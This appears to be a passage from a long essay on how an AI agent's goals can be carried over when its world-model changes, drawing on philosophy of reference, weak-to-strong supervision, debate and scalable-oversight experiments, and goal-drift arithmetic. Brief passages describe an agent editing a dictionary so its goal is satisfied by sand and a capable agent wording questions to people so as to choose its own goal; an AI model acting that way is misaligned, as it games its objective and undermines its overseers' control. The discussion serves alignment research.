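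The designers could instead look for the old case most like the new one and use the earlier self's verdict on that. The verdict on the powder then depends on what they mean by "most like". The powder is chemically closest to ordinary carbon, which the earlier self values, but its atoms are closest in weight to those of ordinary nitrogen, which the earlier self doesn't value.

Chemistry seems the better guide here, because the goal is about bonds between atoms, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should count diamond in atoms or in grams. That choice made no difference when every carbon atom had the same weight. A gram of carbon-14, however, contains only about 86% as many atoms as a gram of ordinary carbon. With carbon-14 available, an agent that counts atoms will prefer a gram of ordinary diamond to a gram of carbon-14 diamond, while an agent that counts grams will be indifferent.

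Carbon-14 also decays into nitrogen, with a half-life of about 5,700 years. This matters if the agent wants diamond to last for a million years, but not if it wants as much diamond as possible at the end of the week. Atoms never change type in the old model, so nobody had a reason to specify which of these the goal was.

In Arbital's other example, someone who cares about people has to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language (sentences built inside sentences). Suppose the designers measure similarity by three features: reasoning, empathy and language. A chimpanzee differs from a typical person in one feature and from a stone in two, so the nearest old case is a person. If the designers weight language three times as heavily as each of the other features,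 the chimpanzee is three units from a person and two from a stone, so the nearest old case is a stone. The new weighting changes the earlier self's verdict on the chimpanzee without changing its verdicts on people or stones.

The method works well when every reasonable measure picks the same old case. Arbital suggests separating that part of the problem from the rest by asking how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the element's only isotope, or version. After the agent discovers nuclei, the nearest old case to an ordinary diamond would then still be an ordinary diamond, whichever features the designers compare. The choice of measure becomes a question of value when extra detail divides one old category into several new ones.

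### Cases the old goal left open

Perhaps the earlier self should return no verdict on the powder because no verdict is correct. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this possibility "open texture" in 1945. As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain it in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Past use of the words "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle whether they apply in these cases.

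Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They can't remove open texture in the same way, because they don't know in advance where the doubt will arise. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the word "mother" as an example. People once took for granted that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and usually that she raised it. Medicine has made it possible for three different women to do these things. If an agent had the goal of protecting a child's mother, its earlier self could have applied that goal confidently for years without having any basis for choosing between the three.

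If that is the situation, any number the earlier self gave would be made up, and silence is the accurate answer. But silence can also mean that the earlier self doesn't know enough. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for failing to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge, and the designers need to separate them too. If the earlier self has no verdict on a sealed jar because it can't see inside, they should open the jar. But more facts may not help it decide which woman is the mother. To tell these cases apart, the designers can ask it to name an observation that would settle the matter, which it can easily do for the jar.

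The designers could find some of these gaps before the change with a method from Papineau's *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996). He argues that the definition of a scientific term is usually imprecise, because some beliefs about the thing clearly belong to the definition, others clearly don't, and the rest are undecided. For "carbon", the belief that it burns to a gas that clouds limewater might clearly belong, the belief that it comes from coal seams clearly doesn't, and the belief that it weighs 12 units per atom might be undecided. The imprecision does no harm while a single thing fits both the beliefs that clearly belong and the undecided ones. But carbon-14 burns to the same gas and weighs 14 units per atom, so somebody has to decide whether weight was part of the definition.

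Papineau suggests finding out how people use a term by asking what they would say if a given belief about it turned out to be false. Designers could ask the earlier self such questions while it still has its old model: "If something burned and bonded like type 6 but weighed 14 units, would you count it?" The question doesn't mention neutrons, so the earlier self may be able to answer it. If it says it would be unsure, the designers have found an open case before anything depends on it. But they have to think of the right belief to question. They might well ask about weight and forget to ask whether atoms could change type by themselves.

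When a term does need refining, Papineau doubts that there is generally an objective reason to refine it one way rather than another. Scientists once thought that electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, were both fluids that flowed between bodies. Both beliefs were wrong, but scientists now say that electricity exists and isn't a fluid, while caloric doesn't exist. Papineau suspects that this difference had more to do with whether the scientists involved wanted to appear as heirs to a tradition or as rebels against it.

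He finds this harmless for science, where it is only a choice of words, but it would matter a great deal for a goal. An agent meant to store electricity would have continued after the discovery, while one meant to store caloric would have had nothing left to do, although the two discoveries had much the same structure. So the designers shouldn't let the later self's vocabulary decide whether an old goal survives.

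### Whether the old word already settled the case

The history of "mass" provides a harder example, because the old physics can describe the cases that cause trouble and gives confident verdicts on them. In relativity, an object's proper mass is the same at any speed, while its relativistic mass grows as it moves faster:

$$m_{rel} = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $m_0$ is the proper mass, $v$ the speed of the object and $c$ the speed of light. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field asked which of the two quantities Newton's followers had been talking about. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), he answered that their word "mass" partially referred to both, without referring determinately to either. Papineau agrees that both quantities fit the original definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter.

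An agent that knows only Newton's physics might have the goal of collecting as much mass as possible. Relativity distinguishes proper mass from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. At 30 kilometres per second, about the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the two differ by five parts in a billion, so the agent could go for centuries without any sign that its goal was ambiguous. At 80% of the speed of light, a ball with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of about 1.67 kilograms. A later self that values relativistic mass can therefore get more of it by accelerating the objects it already has, but doing so would be pointless for one that values proper mass.

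Suppose the designers ask the earlier self whether it would rather have that ball or 1.5 kilograms of lead at rest. The question will not seem strange to it, because Newton's physics permits any speed. If the record gives the ball's weight before launch, the earlier self will put its mass at 1 kilogram and prefer the lead. If the record gives the ball's momentum and speed, it will divide momentum by speed, get 1.67 kilograms, and prefer the ball. Both answers apply the old model correctly, but neither reveals which mass the agent valued all along, and on Field's view there was no fact about which one it valued.

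Even if he is right, some of the earlier self's verdicts are still useful. Two kilograms of lead at rest is more than the ball on either reading, so the designers can rely on that comparison. They can test other verdicts the same way if they know the candidate readings.

Others would reject the claim that the old goal was ambiguous. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the causal theory of reference, which holds that people attach a word to a sample, and that from then on the word refers to whatever kind of thing the sample was, even if everyone who uses it has false beliefs about that kind. On this account, "type 6" may always have referred to nuclei with six protons. Some philosophers similarly hold that "mass" always referred to proper mass, which is the same for every observer. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) criticizes the traditional doctrine that the meaning of a term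 is a concept. On that doctrine, an agent without the concept of a proton could hardly have meant "nuclei with six protons" by "carbon".

If they are right, what the old goal covers is a question for physics, and the later self is better placed to answer it than the earlier self. The philosopher Raatikainen explains that the idea is attractive for the history of science because it lets people compare two theories as long as their terms refer to the same things, even if the meanings have changed. He adds that many philosophers of science have criticized the causal theory.

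Papineau gives two reasons for preferring the older account. The first is that the causal theory threatens to supply referents for words that have none. Chemists used to explain burning by a substance called phlogiston, and on the causal theory that word would refer to air without its oxygen. An agent with the goal of collecting phlogiston would then start removing oxygen from air, when it should conclude that there is nothing to collect. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls such goals warrantless and gives the example of searching for a sister who never existed. Papineau's second reason is that physicists introduced words such as "quark" and "neutrino" for things they had only conjectured, so they had no sample to attach the words to. An agent could also have a goal about something that has only been conjectured.

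Even where samples exist, they may not determine which kind the goal refers to. The diamond agent's original samples consisted of atoms with six protons, and nearly all of those atoms also had six neutrons. "Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" are both legitimate kinds in physics, but only the first includes carbon-14. Putnam answered that the kind depends on the sample's important properties, normally those of its inner structure, but Shapiro and Roberts quote his admission that importance is relative to interests. They point out that a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. A jeweller and an archaeologist who dates bones could likewise disagree about whether the difference between carbon-12 and carbon-14 is important. The agent's interests are its goal, so under the causal theory, what the goal refers to depends on the goal itself. The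 theory helps even less with chimpanzees, because the question there is how much to care about them, and no discovery about their inner structure will answer that alone.

### Teaching the earlier self

If the earlier self can't judge the powder because it doesn't know about neutrons, the designers could teach it. But the lesson would give it part of the new world-model, so the designers may then be consulting something closer to the later self, whose values were the reason for the check.

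Teaching the simplest agents doesn't even produce a verdict. The corridor agent stores one number for each of its four positions. The designers can give it new tables that describe a corridor with five positions, but its list of values will still have four entries. Somebody has to write the fifth, and that person makes the decision for the earlier self. Teaching can help only if the agent has something more general than a list that it can apply to new cases, such as a labelling rule or reasons for its preferences.

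An agent of that sort may need less teaching than the dilemma suggests. Papineau describes a technique, due to Frank Ramsey and developed by Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, for replacing a theory's new terms with descriptions in words people already understand. Instead of saying "atoms", for example, one can say that matter has smallest parts that chemistry can separate, and that these parts differ from one element to another and combine in simple whole-number ratios. The designers could describe neutrons to the diamond agent in the same way. They could say that most atoms contain small parts that add to the atom's weight but barely affect its bonds, and that the atoms in the powder have two more of these parts than usual.

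The earlier self doesn't have to believe this. As Papineau notes, a person can understand what a theory's terms would refer to without believing the theory. The designers can ask the earlier self to suppose that such parts exist and say whether it would still want the diamond. This weakens both sides of the dilemma, but the old model must contain suitable words, such as "inside", "part" and "weight", and must allow atoms to have parts. Arbital's agent would fail the second requirement, because every hypothesis it can consider is a universe whose basic objects are atoms.

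A description may also not be enough if the value of the new thing lies in what it is like to experience it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers a person who could become a vampire. Vampires all recommend it, but the person can't know what it is like until they have done it, and it will change what they care about. So they can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking which they prefer. Paul thinks becoming a parent can be like this. She suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to find out what the new life, with its new preferences, will be like.

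Paul's argument applies to some translated goals more than others. The diamond agent doesn't care what it is like to have extra neutrons, so it can learn everything relevant to its goal from a description. An agent whose goal is to give people good experiences might face the vampire problem if its later self discovered a new kind of experience. Her solution wouldn't help the designers much in that case, because an earlier self that says it is curious to see what its successor will value has not approved the successor's goal.

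Where a description isn't enough, the natural reply to the dilemma is to teach the earlier self in small steps. People learn new concepts every day and remain recognizably the same. Learning what an isotope is, for example, does not usually change someone's values. But small risks can add up. If each of 50 lessons has an independent 1% chance of altering the agent's values, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will.

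The designers can look for such changes by repeating the recorded cases after every lesson. If a copy that used to value diamond above graphite no longer does, they should discard it. It is encouraging if all the old verdicts stay the same, but a copy that counts carbon-14 as carbon and one that doesn't can both pass this test. So the designers also need evidence that the verdict on the powder came from the earlier self and not from the lesson.

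One way to get it is to teach several fresh copies differently. Suppose ten copies learn about neutrons from different examples and in a different order. If all ten value the new diamond, the details of the lesson probably didn't matter. If five accept it and five reject it, the designers should treat the case as one without a verdict. As with translators, though, a shared bias can produce agreement, and even the name "carbon-14" suggests that the powder is a form of carbon. Some copies should hear it described as a strange form of nitrogen, and others by the number of particles alone. (A teacher who deliberately chooses the wording to get a yes is coaching the copy.)

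Some lessons matter more than they appear to because they remove a reason for the goal. Pärnpuu imagines a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, and who then stops believing in God. She may still want to help them and find a new justification in common decency. He points out that people usually have several reasons for what they value, so losing one often changes nothing. A person might object to stealing because it is dishonest and illegal, and because thieves once robbed them. An agent with only one reason could lose the goal along with it. Before teaching a copy something new, the designers can ask it why it holds the goal and whether it would still hold it if that reason were false.

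### Approving a successor in general terms

The earlier self may be able to judge the later self without new concepts. A chess player who can't predict any of a much stronger player's moves can still be confident that the stronger player will win. Similarly, the earlier self might approve the later self by checking how it chooses its actions, without predicting what they will be. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that a writer can't work out what characters much more intelligent than himself would do. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) describes the problem.

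In a simple version, an agent acts only when it has proved that the action will achieve its goal $G$, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can approve the successor without knowing which actions it will take, as long as it knows that whatever the successor proves is true. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes an obstacle to this. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. An agent that relies on one such system therefore can't establish that a successor with the same system is trustworthy. It can approve a successor with a weaker system, but if every generation does this, each successor's system will be weaker than the last.

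Researchers have proposed ways around the obstacle, including agents that rely on probabilities instead of proofs. But even a complete solution would not show whether the goal was translated correctly, because the argument starts from two agents with the same goal $G$. After a change of world-model, the successor proves things about a translated goal $G'$. The earlier self could therefore learn that the successor reliably pursues $G'$ without knowing whether $G'$ is about diamond.

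The earlier self might approve the rule that produces $G'$, rather than $G'$ itself. Arbital lists this as a subject for future work, which would include a proof that an agent that looks for the objects of its goal in each new model can "tile", meaning it can approve successors built in the same way. Arbital also lists two safeguards. The agent should have no motive to change the world so that the rule identifies its goal in a convenient way, and it should treat the boundaries of its categories as facts about the past that its future choices can't affect.

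An earlier self could judge both safeguards without knowing what a neutron is. If the rule defines carbon as whatever the designers' dictionary calls carbon, the agent has a reason to edit the dictionary so that it calls sand carbon. If the rule instead refers to the dictionary as it stood on the day the agent started work, editing it achieves nothing. The earlier self can see that the second rule is safer, although it can't tell whether either rule will count the powder as carbon.

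### Experiments with weaker judges

Research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves provides some experimental evidence about judges that know less than the systems they judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used small language models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the gap the larger model closed between the supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the larger model scores 90% with correct labels, a score of 75% with the supervisor's labels closes half the gap.

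When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the larger model typically recovered about half the gap on a set of language tasks. With a training method that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels, it recovered nearly 80%. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where the larger models usually recovered only about 10%. That task is the closest of the three kinds they studied to judging a goal. (The remaining kind was chess puzzles.)

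The larger model could outperform its supervisor because it had already learned the tasks well in earlier training, so imperfect labels were enough to show which task to perform. This is encouraging for translated goals, because the later self has far more knowledge than the earlier self, and the old verdicts might be enough to point it to the right concept. But the verdicts have to single out that concept rather than a neighbouring one that fits the same samples, such as a count of electrons.

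Asking a judge for more verdicts helps only if its mistakes are random. If a weak judge is wrong on 30% of cases at random, its majority answer across 101 cases of the same kind will be right more than 99.99% of the time. But an earlier self that measures only electrons will mistake singly ionized nitrogen for carbon in all 101 cases, because both have six electrons.

Other experiments let the judge hear arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested judges on questions about a story they hadn't read. Two stronger models that had the text argued for different answers and could support them with quotations. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges 88%, compared with 60%. So a judge can make good use of information even when its only sources are more capable than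 it is and partly untrustworthy. However, these judges lacked facts about the story but already had the concepts they needed, such as lying or inheriting a house, and could tell whether a quotation supported a claim.

The advantage of argument depends on the task and the gap in ability. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tested weaker models overseeing stronger ones in four games and measured the gap on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would be expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker, oversight had an estimated success rate of about 52% in a debate game. The estimate was below 14% in each of the other three games, which involved detecting a hidden opponent, finding a deliberate flaw in computer code and judging strategy in a war game.

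In these studies the weaker judge is worse at reasoning, or has less information, or both. The diamond agent's earlier self, by contrast, may reason just as well as the agent does after discovering nuclei, and the designers can give it any record they like, but its model lacks some of the distinctions in the case. A closer experiment would use two models of equal size, one of them trained on text with everything about isotopes removed. Researchers could then give both models the same goal, teach the one that lacked isotopes about them in different ways, and compare its verdicts on carbon-14 with the other model's. If the taught model's verdicts on carbon-14 varied with the lesson while its verdicts on ordinary carbon stayed the same, that would count against relying on a taught earlier self, however small the lessons were.

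## Extending the goal to cases without a verdict

The designers can't teach the earlier self everything, so the later self will sometimes have to act in situations where the earlier self has no verdict. The earlier self's existing verdicts usually fit several translated goals, which may imply different actions in the new situation. The designers therefore need a rule for how the later self should act while more than one translated goal still fits.

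### Three candidates and four new batches

A factory robot's old model might contain only Armstrong's rubes (smooth red cubes, worth 1 each) and bleggs (furred blue eggs, worth 0). Its new model describes objects by colour, texture and shape. Three translated goals match every old verdict: counting red objects, counting smooth objects and counting cubes. The earlier self can't choose between them because its model contains no objects that mix these features.

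The robot can make one batch of objects today. Four of the possible batches contain mixed objects, and the fifth is the familiar product.

| Batch | Value if red counts | Value if smooth counts | Value if cubes count | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 red, furred eggs | 110 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| 100 blue, smooth cubes | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 0 |
| 25 red, smooth eggs, 25 red, furred cubes and 25 blue, smooth cubes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
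| 80 red, smooth eggs | 80 | 80 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| 40 rubes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The robot could act on the simplest candidate, judge each option by the lowest value any candidate gives it, avoid new cases, ask people, or apply preferences about how its values should grow. These rules can lead it to make different batches.

### Acting on the simplest candidate

A goal is simple here if a short program can compute it. For a robot with a camera, the simplest candidate is probably counting red objects, because averaging the colour of an image takes less code than detecting fur or corners. The robot will therefore make 110 red, furred eggs. The rule of choosing the simplest goal is easy to apply, and it also excludes contrived goals such as counting red objects until next Tuesday and blue ones afterwards.

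But simplicity depends on the robot's sensors. For a robot that sorts objects by touch, counting smooth objects is probably simplest, so it will make 100 blue cubes. Two robots with the same old verdicts would then make products with no feature in common.

The simplest goal can also be wrong in a more predictable way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said he didn't want to rely too much on simplicity. He imagined an AI trained on videos of happy people. The goal of producing more such videos fits the training data perfectly, and he expects it to rank above the goal of making real people happy. He thinks the goal about real people will rank close behind, since it is much easier to fit to the videos than a goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief that he hadn't proved. If he is right, the designers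 should keep the goals that rank just below the top one.

### Compromising between candidates

A more cautious robot could find each batch's lowest value under any of the candidate goals and choose the batch where this is highest. It would then make the mixed batch of 75 objects, which is worth 50 under all three goals. If the right goal is to count red objects, this batch is worth 60 units less than the red eggs. But the robot is sure of getting 50 as long as the right goal is one of the three.

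This rule depends heavily on which candidates are listed. Suppose someone adds a goal that counts red objects before the change of model and subtracts them afterwards. This goal matches every recorded verdict, because they all date from before the change. But it gives the mixed batch −50 and the familiar rubes −40. The highest worst-case value is now 0, which the robot can get by making nothing.

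Averaging the candidates is less fragile. A robot that does this will make the blue cubes, worth 67 on average, although they are worth nothing if only red counts. Armstrong has suggested a compromise with diminishing returns, such as adding the logarithms of the values. Using natural logarithms, and adding 1 to each value first to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the mixed batch scores 11.8, the rubes 11.1 and the blue cubes 9.2. The compromise favours batches that do reasonably well under every goal, without ranking them only by their lowest value.

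No compromise works well between goals that are exact opposites. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of someone who wants a high bank balance. This goal could be extended so that they always want it high, or so that they want it low once some unrelated number, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, passes a threshold. Beyond the threshold the two goals average to zero, so the agent has no reason to do anything. Armstrong agreed that mixing fails for directly opposed values and called conservative mixing a placeholder. He would ignore a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to it. He also expected odd candidates to cancel out, because for every goal that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. If the original value is $X$, the average of $X$, $-X$ and $2X$ is $2X/3$, so the agent still aims in the right direction. But this works only if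 someone has included the doubled version among the candidates.

### Avoiding new cases

The robot could also stay with what the earlier self approved and make 40 rubes. This is clearly wasteful here, since the mixed batch is better under every candidate goal, but it doesn't require the right goal to be on the robot's list.

Armstrong supports a version of this rule for moral questions. People don't need to work out how to treat a species of willing slaves if nobody creates one. He told AXRP that legal equality has been fairly easy to extend partly because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear, and that it would have been harder if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers.

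The rule gives no guidance when every option is new, as they all are for the diamond agent after the discovery of nuclei. The designers also have to word the rule carefully. A robot that avoids making red eggs is harmless, but one that prevents red eggs from existing may destroy ones other people have made.

### Asking people

The robot could instead show someone a red, smooth egg and ask whether it should count. If they say yes, that rules out the goal of counting cubes, and the robot will make 80 red, smooth eggs, worth 80 under both remaining goals. If they say no, only the goal of counting cubes is left, and the robot will make 100 blue cubes.

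Armstrong has proposed a measure of how badly a goal has splintered, which can also help decide whether a question is worth asking. Let $V_i(b)$ be the value of batch $b$ under candidate $i$, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that candidate, which is higher for goals that are simpler and fit the old verdicts better. The measure is

$$\sum_i w_i \max_b V_i(b) \;-\; \max_b \sum_i w_i V_i(b)$$

The left term is the average value the robot would get if it could serve each candidate separately, and the right term is the best it can do with a single compromise. With equal weights, these are about 103 and 67, so the measure is about 37. If the robot would otherwise choose by the average, this is also the most that a complete answer could be worth. The single question about the egg raises the expected value from 67 to 87, so it is worth asking if doing so loses less than 20 units of value.

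People may not have an answer, however. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined, and asking more questions helps only with the first kind. People's answers also reflect what they want now, which may differ from what the earlier self wanted. In the interview, he called asking humans a stopgap for current systems and said it will eventually stop working. A sufficiently capable agent could predict which wording of a question will get a yes and which will get a no, so by picking the wording it would in effect choose its own goal.

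### Preferences about how values should grow

People often extend their values by appealing to other preferences, such as a preference for consistency or for treating similar cases alike. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences. His favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote that phrase didn't intend this extension, but it follows fairly directly. An agent could extend its goal similarly, by choosing the candidate that best fits its meta-preferences.

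Suppose the earlier self preferred that nobody should be able to satisfy its goal by a superficial change. Paint can make an object red and a razor can make it smooth, so the later self rules out both goals and makes 100 blue cubes. If the factory's customers wanted red objects, the cubes are useless to them, however well the robot followed its own principles. The word "superficial" also comes from the old model, so it needs translating like the goal. Reshaping an egg into a cube might count as superficial too.

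The order in which the agent applies its preferences can also matter. Armstrong describes two options, fitting the particular values to the meta-preferences or the reverse, and says nobody knows which works better. A simple agent, such as the one in de Blanc's corridor, has no meta-preferences to consult.

### Experiments with several hypotheses

All the rules for comparing candidates can be used only after someone has found the candidates. Armstrong considers finding them the harder part, and most machine learning methods produce only one candidate. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a way to produce several. Their running example is a set of pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a program could learn to recognize either the animal or the background.

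Their method, DivDis, trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to label the old pictures correctly. The method also gives the heads new pictures without labels, such as cows in a desert, and penalizes mutual information between their predictions, which is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about another's. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because a head could use the same feature as another head and give the opposite answer. After training, a person labels a few of the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

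In one test, the labelled pictures always showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the group of new pictures where each method did worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while an ordinary pair of separately trained networks scored 34.8%. Using a few labels to select the better of the two ordinary networks raised this only to 36.0%, apparently because neither had learned to identify the bird by its own features. In the tests with such complete correlations, DivDis with 4 labels outperformed two other methods that used 128.

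Lee and colleagues also found that people can sometimes choose a head without any new labels. They trained two heads on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. The heads gave the same answer on an old picture, but a visualization showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. When translated goals agree on a case, designers might similarly compare which features of the case each goal responds to.

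The method is less reliable than these results suggest. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that such methods are highly sensitive to the unlabelled cases and can do much worse when the mix of cases doesn't suit the method. The best choice of learning algorithm also depended on those cases, and adding more hypotheses didn't solve the problem in practice. Armstrong gave an example on AXRP that helps explain this sensitivity. If a picture shows one zero above another, people see two features, the upper digit and the lower one. But every curve of each digit could also serve as a feature, and only further pictures can show which features can occur without the others. The designers' choice of new cases will therefore partly determine which candidates they find for the translated goal.

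In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to an agent's goal. They used the video game in which Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Their program, ACE, first learned from such levels which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, recording the first 50 time steps of each without receiving any reward. It used these records to produce two candidate goals, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

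They tested four agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose one goal | 71.70% |

The person only had to choose between two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the goals valued highly. That choice improved on averaging by about 6 percentage points. The experiment compares two of the extension rules directly, but in only one game and with only two candidate goals. Armstrong and colleagues describe the algorithm as proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. They also didn't test an agent trained with the true reward on the new levels, so it isn't clear whether the remaining 28% failure rate came from a wrong goal or from poor play.

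More varied training can make these methods unnecessary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment but placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level. That was enough for the agent to go for coins anywhere in the level. So when designers look for old records that separate two features, even a small separation may be enough to show which one matters.

### Can a safe extension be repeated?

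If a method can safely extend the goal to a few new cases, the designers might treat its answers as further verdicts and run it again. Some alignment researchers have used this possibility to argue that no such method can exist.

Their argument concerns a factual question, such as whether a diamond is in its vault, that people can answer reliably in a set of easy cases. Suppose a method learns from these cases, never answers yes when the truth is no, and correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. The designers can add that case to the easy set and start again. Each round is safe, so the combined answers are safe too. If every round adds a case, the process stops only when it has covered every case.

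But some of those cases would make people revise their concepts, in ways that depend on what they value. Suppose a machine rearranges the atoms of a diamond into its mirror image. Most owners would say they still have their diamond. If a surgical robot does the same to a dog, the dog will look healthy and then starve, because its body can't use ordinary food. A method that extends "healthy" correctly would have to treat mirroring as harmless for the diamond but fatal for the dog. The easy cases contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear how the method could have learned this distinction from them. A method that stopped extending at the right point would face the same problem, because it would have to identify which changes people care about.

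The researchers acknowledge that they didn't find a formal contradiction, and critics have disputed several steps. One objection is that repetition can't create information. If the method has already drawn every justified conclusion from the original cases, it can't learn anything more from those conclusions. The proponents agree, but reply that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation, and that the open question is how much follows from the original cases.

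A second objection is that the method can't be perfectly safe, and small risks add up over many rounds. The proponents suggest requiring several methods with different sensors to agree, but the methods may all make the same mistake.

The process can also improve in every round without ever improving much. One critic imagined a program that judges whether an essay is about astrology. In each round, it learns to remove one more blank space from the end of an essay before judging it. It can keep improving this way forever and learn only to ignore blank spaces.

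Others object to the assumption that every case has a true answer. They would let the method answer "ambiguous", so that an agent could choose plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. This amounts to the rule of avoiding new cases. The proponents reply that recognizing ambiguous cases requires knowing people's values.

Suppose the factory robot finds a rube that glows, which no rube had done before. All three candidate goals give this object 1, so the robot can safely count it, provided that one of the three is right. Recording that verdict rules out none of the goals, because all three match it. If the list of candidates is fixed, a second round therefore can't settle any case that the first couldn't. To decide about a red, furred egg, the robot needs something new, such as an answer from a person or a preference for simpler goals.

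### When each step passes but the whole does not

An agent that keeps learning will change its model many times. The designers might approve each translated goal by comparing it with the one before, but Armstrong gives an example in which every step looks fine even though the overall change doesn't.

An agent begins in a training room where every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. It can see only colour, and its goal is to count red objects. Its model then expands to the outside world, where colour and shape vary independently, but it still sees only colour. The only natural way to carry the goal over is to keep counting red objects. When the agent later learns to see shape, it has already been counting red objects of every shape, so it naturally continues to do so.

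But comparing the final model directly with the training room gives two equally good translations, "count red objects" and "count cubes". This ambiguity was there from the start, but the intermediate step hid it.

If the agent makes the same discoveries in the reverse order, it can end up with a different goal. Suppose it learns to see shape while it is still in the training room. Counting cubes is then a faultless translation, and the agent keeps counting cubes when it goes outside. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original training situation instead of with the latest translation.

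### How small changes add up

Even without such ambiguities, small errors can accumulate. Suppose each model change alters 1% of the agent's verdicts, independently of earlier changes, and no altered verdict changes back. After 50 model changes, about 39% of the verdicts will have changed, by the same arithmetic as for the risk from 50 lessons.

Allowing some verdicts to change back doesn't help much. If every verdict is a yes or a no and has a 1% chance of flipping at each step, about 32% will differ from the original after 50 steps.

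If the designers accept any version that differs from the previous one on at most 2% of verdicts, all 50 steps will pass. If they compare every version with the first one instead, the third step will fail, because by then about 3% of the verdicts have changed.

But the first version becomes a less useful judge as changes accumulate. If each change leaves it able to describe only 95% of the situations it could before, it will be able to judge only about 8% of them after 50 changes. It will also reject the designers' deliberate corrections. The immediately previous version can judge far more of the current situations, so the designers may want to check against both versions and look into any case where the first one disagrees.

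Reusing the same test cases also lets errors build up unnoticed. Suppose the designers keep 300 recorded verdicts and reject any change that alters one of them. A change that alters a random 1% of all verdicts will pass this test about 5% of the time. If the agent keeps proposing such changes, the ones that pass will be those whose errors happen to fall outside the 300 cases. After 50 accepted changes, the agent will still match every recorded verdict, but about 39% of its other verdicts will have changed. Having the first version judge new cases for each test would reveal this.

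### Repair between changes

Goertzel claims that an agent can go through thousands of changes without drifting far if it repairs its goal between them. He measures drift by how far the agent is from securely holding the goal. Changes and accidental damage increase drift, and repair reduces it. If repair reliably undoes more drift than the next round of change and damage adds, drift stays below a fixed limit. If it doesn't, the agent can lose the goal completely in a finite number of steps, even though each step looks harmless.

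Suppose, for example, that each change adds 1 point of drift and repair then removes 20% of the total. Drift approaches but never exceeds 5 points just after a change and 4 points after repair. Without repair, it would reach 50 points after 50 changes. If repair instead removes a fixed 0.9 points per round, drift grows by 0.1 points per round without limit.

Goertzel adds that an agent with more time for repair can make bigger changes. Running the 20% repair twice between changes removes 36% of the drift, so each change can add 1.8 points without raising the 5-point ceiling. He also argues that the agent still needs to check changes beforehand, because one large enough change could destroy everything it would use to rebuild the goal.

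He proposes a test that is also relevant to translation. Engineers would check whether different repair processes, starting from the same damage, always rebuild the same goal. If they don't, he concludes that the agent never had one definite goal. The factory robot would fail this test if one process rebuilt its goal from memories of colour and another from memories of shape.

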